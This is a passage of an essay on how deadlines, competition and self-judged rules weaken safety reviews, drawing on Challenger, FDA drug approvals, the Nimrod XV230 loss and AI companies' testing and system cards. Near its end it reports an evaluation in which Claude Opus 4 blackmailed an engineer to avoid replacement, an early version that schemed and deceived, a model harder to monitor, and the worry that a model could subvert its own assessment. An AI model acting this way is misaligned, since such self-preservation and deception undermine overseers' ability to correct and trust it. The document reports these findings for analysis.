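The sociologist Charles Perrow made a different objection, that Vaughan had substituted culture for power. Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch because they had not come to regard launching in freezing weather as normal, and their superiors overruled them. NASA was also Thiokol's customer, under a contract estimated at $800 million. Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that NASA might give the work to a competitor if the seals were not fixed, and he thought the managers were "under a lot of pressure" that night. Mason said that NASA's remarks made little difference to him.

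Vaughan's explanation works best for the years before 1986, when both engineers and managers approved flights with damaged seals. It also helps explain why Mulloy thought 24 successes were an answer. It is less convincing about the half-hour in which Thiokol reversed its recommendation, because the engineers had just refused to treat this launch as a normal one. Perrow's objection and Lund's testimony explain that reversal better.

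NASA was under mounting pressure to launch more often, and the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported the commission's concern that the agency was downgrading safety and quality control at the same time. But one launch cannot show how much a deadline usually adds to the risk, especially when people studied that launch because it ended in disaster.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Statistics are better for medicines, because a regulator approves many of them and records what happens afterwards. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected fees from drug companies and in return has aimed to finish its reviews by set dates. The goal is to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

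Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested the effect in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2008). They modelled how the chance of approval changed during a review and found that approvals bunched in the weeks just before the deadlines. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

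| What happened after approval | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| A new black-box warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stopped selling at least one dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups. If regulators eventually withdrew 2% of the other drugs, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that they withdrew about 10% of the deadline drugs. The confidence interval would put that figure between 2.6% and 36%. The range is wide because regulators withdraw so few drugs that a handful of cases can change the result substantially.

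In a 2008 letter to the journal, FDA staff, including Clark Nardinelli and Michael Lanthier, objected that the data contained errors and that the finding did not survive correction. Carpenter's team replied that the association remained after it corrected the data. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) again found that decisions piled up before deadlines and that this was linked to later safety problems. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that this analysis also had clear errors and omitted obvious confounding variables. In their own regressions, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Lanthier and Nardinelli had signed the 2008 letter, so they were not neutral, but small changes can easily overturn a result that depends on so few withdrawals.

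Confounding is a serious concern. A drug with puzzling data takes longer to review, so it is more likely to reach the deadline, and it may also be more dangerous. Drugs approved near the deadline could therefore have a worse safety record even if nobody rushed the reviews.

Calendar dates provide a partial test of whether deadlines affect safety, because the date doesn't make a drug harder to judge. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges had significantly more adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths, particularly the drugs that regulators had rushed most. Deadlines may not be the cause, since officials may also leave their most difficult applications until the end of the month. But the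 pattern makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to the FDA's particular deadlines or to one team's data.

Deadlines also helped patients get effective drugs sooner. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News. None of these studies compares the people harmed by hurried approvals with those helped by earlier ones. The bunching of decisions is well established, but the extra harm is plausible and disputed.

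### How long AI companies test their models

AI companies choose their own release dates, and much of what outsiders know about how long they allow for testing comes from anonymous sources.

The *Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week before the model's launch that May. An unnamed source said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. An OpenAI spokeswoman denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

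In April 2025, eight unnamed people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the *Financial Times* that staff and outside groups now had days for tests that had once taken months. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, while some had less than a week with o3, released in April 2025. METR said publicly at the time that it had tested o3 in a relatively short period.

According to its own dates, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It had begun its tests before the announcement.

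These figures do not show a clear trend because some describe one set of tests, some an outside group's access and some the gap between two announcements. OpenAI also told the *Financial Times* that automated tests had made the work more efficient, and a program can do in an afternoon what once took a team weeks.

Whether automation makes up for a shorter schedule depends on how testers find the dangerous behaviour. One person who had worked on GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some dangerous capabilities emerged only two months into testing. Suppose testers have the same chance every day of finding a particular problem, and take 60 days on average. They would have about a 95% chance of finding it in six months (1 − *e*⁻³) and an 11% chance in a week. If automation made them ten times faster, their chance in a week would rise to 69%, still well below the 95% for six months without it.

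### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Written rules can also let competition affect a review. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a similar clause. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then contribute little to the total risk. In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

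The reasoning is sound for some kinds of misuse. If a criminal can already get help with a weapon from one unprotected model, a second may add little danger. The reasoning works less well for accidents. If two models each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster by acting against their developers' wishes, adding the second raises the chance of at least one disaster from 5% to nearly 10%.

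Such clauses could also spread one company's failure to the rest. If five companies each had an independent 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If the other four then relaxed their rules, each company's safeguards would depend on the least careful of the five. The conditions in OpenAI's clause are meant to prevent that, but OpenAI's own leaders would decide whether it had met them.

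Anthropic went further in February 2026, when a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the commitment to pause training unilaterally. Since September 2023, the policy had committed the company to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors were racing ahead.

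Under the old rule, a company without adequate safeguards had to stop, so the burden of proof fell on those who wanted to go ahead. Without the rule, somebody has to argue for each pause on its merits, probably when rivals are about to release something. Keeping the promise to stop might have been worse than dropping it if it had taken Anthropic out of the field and left development to less careful companies. However, that argument is hard to test, and any company in a race can make it.

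Nine months later, Anthropic paused anyway, delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) and said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models for general use until its filters against misuse improved.

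This is good evidence that competition does not always make companies choose speed, and OpenAI's delays to GPT-6 Astra support the same conclusion. Anthropic's training delay probably had little effect on the wider race. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's leaders also chose this pause themselves, whereas the promise they dropped in February was meant for occasions when they would rather not stop.

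### Are AI companies normalising deviance?

Barkett and colleagues think that AI companies show the same pattern as NASA before Challenger. They find four conditions in AI companies at once: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and weakening independent oversight. Each of their three historical cases mainly illustrates one of these. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalisation of deviance in every industry examined, from rail to healthcare. The review offers limited support because researchers who apply the concept to an industry usually have a reason to expect it there. The three historical cases all ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often organisations under the same conditions avoid one.

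Lemieux and Abouzeid concluded from the incidents of 2026 that normalisation of deviance "remains a hypothesis". It requires an organisation to accept deviations repeatedly, and they had only one episode for each organisation and no long history of decisions. OpenAI resumed its tests in July after a partial repair, which looks like an early step in the pattern. But the leaders handling the July incident had never received the earlier warnings, so they could not have got used to them.

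The two papers disagree less than this suggests, because Barkett and colleagues concede that their evidence is consistent with normalisation but doesn't prove it. Companies that were learning from experience would also revise their policies and lose some staff. Barkett and colleagues propose a test that compares successive versions of the companies' safety policies. The changes should follow new information about safety if companies are learning, but follow competitors' moves and make the rules more permissive if they are normalising deviance.

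So far there is very little evidence with which to run the test. OpenAI added its competitor clause in its second framework, in 2025, after leaving it out of the first, in 2023. Anthropic gave competition as a reason for dropping its pause commitment. Both changes fit the prediction for normalisation. Anthropic's delay in November does not fit, because the company became more cautious without any incident or move by a rival to explain it.

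The February change also differs from the O-ring case because Anthropic announced that it was giving up a commitment and explained why, and critics could object the same day. At NASA, people gradually stopped seeing the O-ring damage as a departure from the design. A decision made openly can still be bad, but this one was closer to the deliberate trade-off that Vaughan thought was missing at NASA.

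An investigator would need something like the shuttle's flight-by-flight record to show normalisation at an AI company, with each anomaly, the reason for accepting it and the limit that applied next time. Astra's reduced monitorability might eventually be the first entry in such a record. If OpenAI accepts a further decline in a later model because Astra caused no disaster, it will be reasoning as Mulloy did about the shuttle's 24 earlier flights.

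## Reviews that produce documents instead of finding hazards

Reviewers who already believe a system is safe may aim to write a document that shows it. They may then treat a hazard they can't resolve as unfinished paperwork. This happened with the safety case for the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft the RAF had flown since 1969. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to the official report as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

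Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led a two-year inquiry. In his October 2009 report, he concluded that a safety case written with proper care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

### The hot duct

A Nimrod crew could shut down an engine in flight and restart it with hot air from another. The air travelled through a cross-feed duct that passed close to fuel pipes at the bottom of a bay in the fuselage, according to a Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) summary of the case. The duct could reach about 400°C, hot enough to ignite leaking fuel.

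The manufacturers had created this danger in three stages. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. In about 1979, British Aerospace connected it to an extra air-conditioning pack, which kept it hot for much longer in flight. In about 1989, the company added permanent in-flight refuelling equipment, and a tank could overflow during refuelling. Both companies' aircraft businesses later became part of BAE Systems.

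The first warnings sounded on XV230 less than 90 seconds after it finished refuelling, and it exploded about six minutes later. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, says the fire broke out where the crew could not reach it and there was no automatic extinguisher. Most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could study it, so the source of the fuel is uncertain. Haddon-Cave thought the most likely source was an overflow, followed by a leaking pipe coupling. A reviewer did not need to know the source, because either way the danger was fuel reaching the duct.

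### How the hazard came to be "Tolerable"

BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case. Its staff went through the aircraft zone by zone to list hazards, then assessed them largely at their desks. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third phase, and QinetiQ, a defence research company, acted as independent adviser. The aircrew and engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the aircraft were based, dealt with the Nimrod's fuel leaks but took no part in the safety case. Very few of them knew it existed, so they had no chance to correct the list of hazards.

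The list did include the fire hazard, as number H73. But BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning nobody had yet shown they were under control, and 30% "Unclassified", with no risk rating. H73 was in both groups. For many of these hazards, BAE only vaguely recommended further work.

The inquiry's findings on each organisation come from the report's summary, as reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

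| Organisation | What it did | What it left to the others |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Rushed the analysis and gave the impression at meetings in 2004 that it was complete | The open hazards, without disclosing how many there were |
| Project team | Gave the task to a fairly junior person, did not read BAE's reports carefully and signed off the work | The analysis to BAE, and independent checks to QinetiQ, which it had not properly appointed as auditor |
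| QinetiQ | Sent someone poorly briefed to the critical meeting, and signed without having read any of BAE's reports | The analysis and the risk ratings |

BAE had not finished assessing the hazard, and the other two organisations had relied on BAE, so it only appeared that three organisations had examined it.

The project team then had to rate the hazards that BAE had left open. It rated H73 "Tolerable", on grounds that Haddon-Cave called inadequate and unrealistic. The team's leader, George Baber, told the inquest that a mistake in the hazard assessment had hidden the risk. According to a BBC report copied into an online forum thread, *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, he dated the rating to a meeting in August 2004, where officials judged an explosion improbable. Haddon-Cave, however, places the project team's rating after BAE's handover. In both accounts,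 a catastrophic hazard looked acceptable because its probability was estimated to be low, as can happen with the American risk matrix.

In November 2004, the hot-air duct on another Nimrod ruptured. Work on the safety case still had four months left, and Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have been a "wake up call".

He traced much of the failure to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. A reviewer who believed this could leave a hazard open without feeling that anyone was in danger. Those 30 years were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed, because the aircraft were ageing and the RAF was using them heavily over Iraq and Afghanistan.

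The belief does not explain Haddon-Cave's finding that BAE deliberately withheld the scale of the open hazards from its customer. A company that thought the gaps were harmless could still have disclosed them.

### Budget cuts

In July 1998, before the work started, an RAF review team warned the Nimrod's managers that the force was trying to keep up its old level of activity with far fewer people and fewer serviceable aircraft. Officials dismissed the team's report as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

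In Haddon-Cave's report, the chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* describes how the ministry's logistics organisation, which included the project team, then had to cut its costs by 20% in about five years. The ministry also abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF and removed a level of senior oversight above Baber, who said he felt "abandoned". A former senior officer told the inquiry that by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead.

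Haddon-Cave concluded that these pressures partly explained the failures of Baber and a colleague but did not excuse them. That seems fair. The cuts help explain why an overstretched team signed what it had not read properly. They do little to explain the failure of QinetiQ, whose only role was to check, or what BAE left out at the handover.

### The companies' replies

On the day the report was published, BAE responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", and QinetiQ wanted time to digest the report but promised to learn from it (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*). The next day, BAE admitted failings in how it had applied its own procedures and apologised "unreservedly" for them (BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, 2009). It did not address the finding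 that it had deliberately kept the open hazards from its customer.

Two weeks later, a member of the public asked BAE's chairman, Dick Olver, about the accident after a lecture. He answered that the inquiry had interviewed only 19 BAE officials and that he would not be blown off course. This account comes from *BAE Chairman dismisses Nimrod Review conclusions* (2009), a press release by CAAT, which campaigns against the arms trade, and it may not give his remarks in full.

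### What is wrong with arguing for safety

Haddon-Cave found similar problems across military safety cases and listed twelve in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). Consultants who had sometimes never seen the equipment wrote documents too long to read, partly to justify their invoices. They gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones and described old aircraft as designed, ignoring decades of wear. Auditors checked whether the writers had followed the process, not whether the argument was sound. Worst of all, the writers assumed from the start that the equipment was safe.

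Most of this was already known. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard evidence that railway safety cases were bureaucratic, that outside consultants wrote them, and that auditors tended to "chase paper trails". Cullen began publishing his findings in 2001, the year BAE started work on the Nimrod.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the method is at fault. In her slides *Cost-Effective Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she argued that someone can always build a case that a system is safe, even when it is dangerous. Confirmation bias leads people to look for evidence that supports the goal they have been given and to interpret doubtful evidence in its favour, so people asked to show that an aircraft is safe will find reasons to think it is.

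Passing a review is weaker evidence of safety the more often dangerous systems also pass. Suppose one aircraft type in ten has a hidden catastrophic hazard. A thorough review might pass only 20% of the dangerous types, though it would also pass only 90% of the safe ones. A type that passes then has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous, down from 10%. A review that mostly produces paperwork might pass 95% of the dangerous types and 99% of the safe ones. A pass then lowers the chance only to 9.6%, so the organisation learns almost nothing from it.

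Such a review can even do harm if people relax after it. Haddon-Cave thought safety cases had become "positively dangerous" for this reason, and BAE's 2004 presentation reassured the people who were supposed to check it.

Leveson would rather have regulators require specific procedures, such as a rigorous hazard analysis. In one example she gives, analysts used her own method to study how an American missile defence system might launch by accident. The method looks for ways that parts of a system can interact dangerously even when each part works as intended. The analysts found so many ways an accidental launch could happen that officials delayed testing and deployment for six months. Leveson is not a neutral judge of a method she invented, but the delay suggests that the analysis found real problems.

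She is less convincing about Nimrod, where her slides state that investigators "placed primary responsibility" for the accident on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave blamed a badly made safety case, and he has called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. Requiring a procedure does not remove confirmation bias. Les Chambers, who had written a safety case for a railway, argued in an email discussion among safety engineers that every system of regulation is open to this bias, because developers supply the evidence and can be selective. Leveson (2014), in *The Next Accident Awaits*, answered that following a specific process is not subject to confirmation bias, but BAE's staff were following a procedure when they listed the Nimrod's hazards.

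### Fantasy documents

The sociologist Lee Clarke studied organisations that had to plan for disasters they could not control. In an essay for University of Chicago Press, he recalls visiting Valdez, Alaska, where a major oil pipeline ends, after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground nearby in 1989. In the public library he found that the town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. He told a former oil worker that the plans he was reading were like "fantasy documents", and the phrase became central to his book *Mission Improbable* (1999).

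A fantasy document promises more than anyone can deliver. The oil companies had plans for cleaning up a spill in the waters off Valdez. But Clarke found that when the spill came, a state official was urgently trying to get aircraft and chemical dispersants, some of which were as far away as Arizona. Clarke thinks organisations keep such plans because they reassure the public and the organisations themselves. In a review of the book, Guillén (2001) called the planners presumptuous and overconfident.

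A fantasy document fails for a different reason than the Nimrod safety case did. BAE could have assessed H73 properly, because the hazard involved fuel and a hot pipe, which investigators later found easy to understand. The Exxon Valdez spill could not have been cleaned up with the equipment available, so a more careful writer would have had to admit that the response plan would not work. Better analysis would have fixed the Nimrod safety case, but the spill plan called for more equipment, fewer tankers, or a public admission that nobody can clean up a spill of that size.

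### What a good safety case can do

Defenders of safety cases answer that the format makes it harder to hide gaps in knowledge. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, accepts the criticisms and tries to make the search for problems part of the method. In his example, the writer of a safety case proposes that an insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use, without assuming that this is true. To support the proposal, the writer must show that each known hazard (dangerously low blood sugar, dangerously high blood sugar and infection) is under control. The writer breaks each of these claims into smaller ones until every claim rests on a piece of evidence, so any reader can see where evidence is missing.

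After each round, the writer attacks the argument. A rebuttal is evidence that a claim is false. An undercutting challenge shows that the evidence doesn't support the claim, though the claim may still be true. Someone might have claimed, for example, that fuel would not reach the Nimrod's hot duct. The aircraft's history of fuel leaks would have been a rebuttal. If the reassuring data came mostly from years when crews seldom refuelled in the air, that would have undercut the claim.

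The Nimrod safety case partly supports the defenders, because it exposed the gap by listing hazard H73 as "Open". The method failed when three organisations accepted the list with four in ten hazards unresolved. A better format would have helped only if one of them had read the list and been willing to reject it.

*Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, by the former North Sea oil platform regulator Peter Wilkinson, replies to Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Wilkinson agrees with Leveson about confirmation bias but argues that a regulator's job is to counter it, and points out that British and Australian offshore regulators challenge each safety case rigorously. He quotes a 2003 study which found good support for the view that safety cases had improved the way oil companies identified hazards. Some companies had never before examined their operations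 in such a structured way. Wilkinson had helped to develop the offshore rules, so he too had a stake in the answer. The Nimrod's safety case faced no such challenge, and the ministry created an independent aviation regulator only after the accident.

Nobody has good evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents, because disasters are rare and companies that write careful safety cases are probably careful in other ways too. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases at the University of York, acknowledge that many of the claimed benefits lack empirical support and that the worry about confirmation bias is credible. It is reasonable to conclude only that a safety case can help reviewers who want to find problems, and that it does little to stop other reviewers from ignoring them.

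### Documents that arrive after the release

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that an AI company write its safety case before a major decision, have an independent third party review it, and give it to the people who decide. System cards don't have to argue that a model is safe, but it still matters whether the card existed before the decision and whether a bad result could have changed that decision.

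Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, Google's term for a system card. The company called the release experimental and said it had tested the model for safety. About three weeks later it published a short card, which the policy researcher Peter Wildeford called sparse, and at the end of April it published a fuller one. In August, 60 British members of parliament accused Google of breaking a promise to be open about its safety tests, made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

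Google published the model card late, but its managers may have had every test result in March. The fuller documentation also included an awkward finding, that the model's hacking ability had reached a level Google had set as an early warning. But for the first weeks, outsiders could not tell whether Google had finished its review. Publishing after release also makes it harder for a company to conclude that the model should have been delayed, because the model is already in use.

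xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no card at all, and researchers at rival companies criticised it publicly. The card appeared in August, along with a revised safety framework. In the framework, xAI set a limit for MASK, a test of how often a model lies under pressure. The model could be released if it lied less than half the time. Grok 4 had lied 43% of the time, so it passed.

Readers can't tell whether xAI chose the limit before it knew the score. Even if it did, a model that lied in 49% of these tests would also have passed, so passing is weak evidence that Grok 4 is honest.

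### Rules that a company writes and judges

Every leading company has the same conflict of interest in a milder form. AISafety.info's *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Under each framework, the company writes the threshold, tests its own models and interprets the results.

In February 2026, OpenAI and the Midas Project, the watchdog group, disagreed over what OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required. OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, and the Midas Project accused the company of releasing it without the required safeguards against a model acting on its own. OpenAI answered that those safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests, which measured this indirectly, suggested that the model could not. It conceded that the framework's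 wording was ambiguous.

OpenAI's interpretation may well have been the intended one, but nobody outside the company had the authority to settle the question before the release. A company should not be the one to decide what an ambiguous rule requires of it. OpenAI could at least have published its interpretation before it needed to rely on it.

Most outsiders who have graded the companies' documents have been unimpressed. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave no company better than a C+ overall in its 2025 safety indexes, and none better than a D for its plans to keep control of highly capable AI. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025) compared five companies' frameworks with risk assessment in older industries and judged the frameworks inadequate. MIRI, a research institute that regards advanced AI as a threat to human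 survival, had reached a similar view of the companies long before it read these documents. One of the five was OpenAI's 2023 framework, which the company replaced days after the paper was published. MIRI also warns that an AI model may be able to subvert its own assessment. Haddon-Cave did not have to consider this difficulty, because a Nimrod could not behave better when it was being inspected.

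These grades measure what companies publish, which may differ from what they do. A careful company that publishes little will score badly, and a careless one can raise its grade by publishing better-written documents. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that many AI companies disclose too little about their tests and procedures for anyone to verify their claims. If so, an outside grader is in much the same position as QinetiQ would have been if it had read BAE's reports but never looked at an aircraft.

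Some parts of the frameworks also resemble Clarke's fantasy documents, because a company may promise strong protection against a future model without knowing how to provide it. In July 2026, OpenAI's incident response plan had no protocol for misbehaving models, but this was a simpler gap because staff could write one, and they later began to. A promise to control a model much more capable than its monitors is closer to the oil companies' position, because nobody yet has the means to keep it.

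### When a card contains bad news

Companies sometimes publish findings that they would leave out of a document written only to reassure. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 disclosed that Apollo Research had tested an early version and advised against releasing it, even internally, because it schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic did not release that version and reported that further training had reduced the problem.

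The same card described a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails revealing that another model would soon replace it, and that the engineer responsible for the change was having an affair. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement. The model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs, even when the emails implied that its replacement shared its values. Anthropic released the final model with stronger safeguards and published the blackmail result in the card. In 2026, OpenAI similarly disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

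Disclosures like these show that someone was looking for problems and that nobody removed the results before publication. In this the companies did better than BAE, which had a record of its open hazards but didn't tell its customer how many there were. The disclosures are weaker evidence that the review could have stopped a release. Apollo's advice is the strongest example, because it concerned a version that Anthropic then held back, though the company was still training the model and might have replaced that version anyway.

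A card also changes little after release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how AI companies could borrow from older industries, stresses that a safety case should last from the start of a system's development until its retirement. OpenAI corrected Astra's card within three weeks, but a company will find it harder to reopen a published conclusion when users find a hazard that the card missed, or when a safeguard it relied on stops working.

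## How much better reviews could have foreseen

The people who investigated the Nimrod fire, the Challenger launch and the attack on Hugging Face all knew the outcome before they began. In each case they found warnings that someone had missed or discounted. But an investigator who knows the outcome can easily pick out the warning that mattered, and may underestimate how hard it was to do so beforehand.

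### What knowing the outcome does to judgement

Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a paper from 1975, describes the classic experiments on hindsight bias. Students at two Israeli universities read 150-word accounts of real but obscure events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Each of four other groups read an extra sentence stating that a particular outcome had happened, which was false for three of the four. These are the average estimates for the Gurkha war, with 20 students in each group:

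| Outcome | Students told nothing | Students told that this happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The last column adds up to 171%, although everyone had the same evidence and only one of the outcomes could have happened. Across all the events, hearing that an outcome had happened raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds.

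It also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated this fact 5.78 out of 7 for importance, while students who weren't told the outcome rated it 4.28. An investigator may likewise see a memo as a clear warning only because they know the accident happened.

In a second experiment, 80 students tried to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. The average shift was still 9.2 points. In a third, 94 students guessed what people who did not know the outcome had said, and the shift was 8.7 points. Inquiries face much the same task when they judge what a reasonable manager would have concluded. People also misremember their own predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated how likely various events were.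 Afterwards, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. A witness who sincerely tells an inquiry about long-held doubts may therefore be misremembering them.

Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, records a success with 890 participants in 2021 and failures in 2024 and 2025. A 2004 meta-analysis of 95 studies found a modest average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. Hindsight bias is probably real, but its size in any one inquiry is uncertain.

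Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested a decision much like one in a safety review. A city could pay $100,000 a year for a bridge operator who would prevent a flood costing $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. Of the students who heard the evidence at a planning hearing, 24% chose to hire the operator. Others heard the same evidence at a trial after a flood, and 57% of them held the city liable for not hiring one. Telling some of them to beware of hindsight and imagine other outcomes made no significant difference. People at a trial are asked to assign blame, which may explain part of the gap.

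Hindsight bias of this size matters most when a decision was close. An inquiry might conclude that a disaster had a 20% chance of happening. If knowing the outcome doubled the inquiry's estimate of the odds, its estimate without hindsight would have been about 11%. If knowing the outcome multiplied the estimated odds by 3.5, the largest average shift in Fischhoff's first experiment, it would have been about 7%. Even a 7% chance would justify a small precaution, such as moving 82 people off Rongelap and Ailinginae for a few days. But a precaution that did an eighth as much harm as the disaster would be worth taking at 20% and not at 11%.

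The best protection against hindsight bias is a record from before the event. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching Challenger the night before, and British government scientists questioned the Ajax calculator before the trials began. The case against OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July 2026 is weaker because it relies on combining observations that nobody had combined at the time, and the people who later did so knew which ones to look for.

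### Warnings that come to nothing

Disaster case studies have another weakness, which the sociologist Charles Perrow describes in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his work. Investigators who find conditions A and B at the site of an accident blame them, but nobody investigates the plants that had both conditions and no accident.

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly but weren't, because the wind, time of day or number of people nearby happened to be different. Someone who studied only Bhopal would learn how such a leak can kill thousands of people, but not how rarely that happens.

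Perrow also describes a smaller leak at a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia. Federal inspectors had declared the plant very safe shortly before the leak. When they returned afterwards, they called the plant an accident waiting to happen.

People used the same phrase after an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan Airport in Washington in January 2025. The New Atlantis' *If the Reagan Airport crash was “waiting to happen,” why didn’t anyone stop it?* cites flight records showing that several landing aircraft entered the helicopters' route on a single recent day. The day before the crash, an airliner abandoned its landing to avoid a helicopter flying 100 feet above its altitude limit. People who worked there had always seen such encounters end safely. They could have taken that as reassurance or as a sign of how often the airport was relying on luck.

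The same warnings can seem reliable to an investigator and unreliable to the managers who received them. Suppose an organisation makes 1,000 decisions to test or release something, and ten of them will cause serious harm. Someone raises a warning before eight of those ten, but also before 20% of the 990 harmless decisions, which adds 198 false warnings and brings the total to 206. An investigator who studies the ten harmful decisions will find that a warning preceded 80% of them, but about 96% of all the warnings the managers received were wrong.

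Suppose each delay costs $2 million and gives staff time to remove any danger. The organisation could delay after every warning, or it could first run a check that costs $100,000, detects 90% of real dangers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless plans.

| Response to a warning | Plans delayed | Harms prevented | Total cost | Cost per harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay every time | 206 | 8 | $412 million | $51.5 million |
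| Check first, then delay if the check finds a problem | 27 | 7.2 on average | $74.6 million | $10.4 million |

Delaying every time would be worthwhile if each harm were as bad as the loss of a space shuttle, but not if each were as minor as a chatbot update that annoyed people for a weekend. Checking first prevents nearly as many harms for less than a fifth of the cost. These figures leave out delays that are themselves harmful, such as when patients have to wait for an effective drug.

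So a high rate of false alarms can excuse a manager for carrying on, but it is a poor excuse for not checking whether the warnings are right. The Ajax trials, for instance, went ahead without the promised vibration measurements.

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by studying every decision of a given kind, as Carpenter's team did with drug approvals. Nobody has published a comparable record of weapons tests or AI releases that includes warnings of harms that never happened.

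### Accidents that no review could list

Perrow's main argument is that some systems will have accidents however well people run and review them. He calls these normal accidents because they are inevitable, though they may be rare. They happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear power stations. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that operators don't expect and can't easily see. In a tightly coupled one, events follow quickly in a fixed order, so a failure spreads before anyone can intervene. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can cover for an absent teacher.

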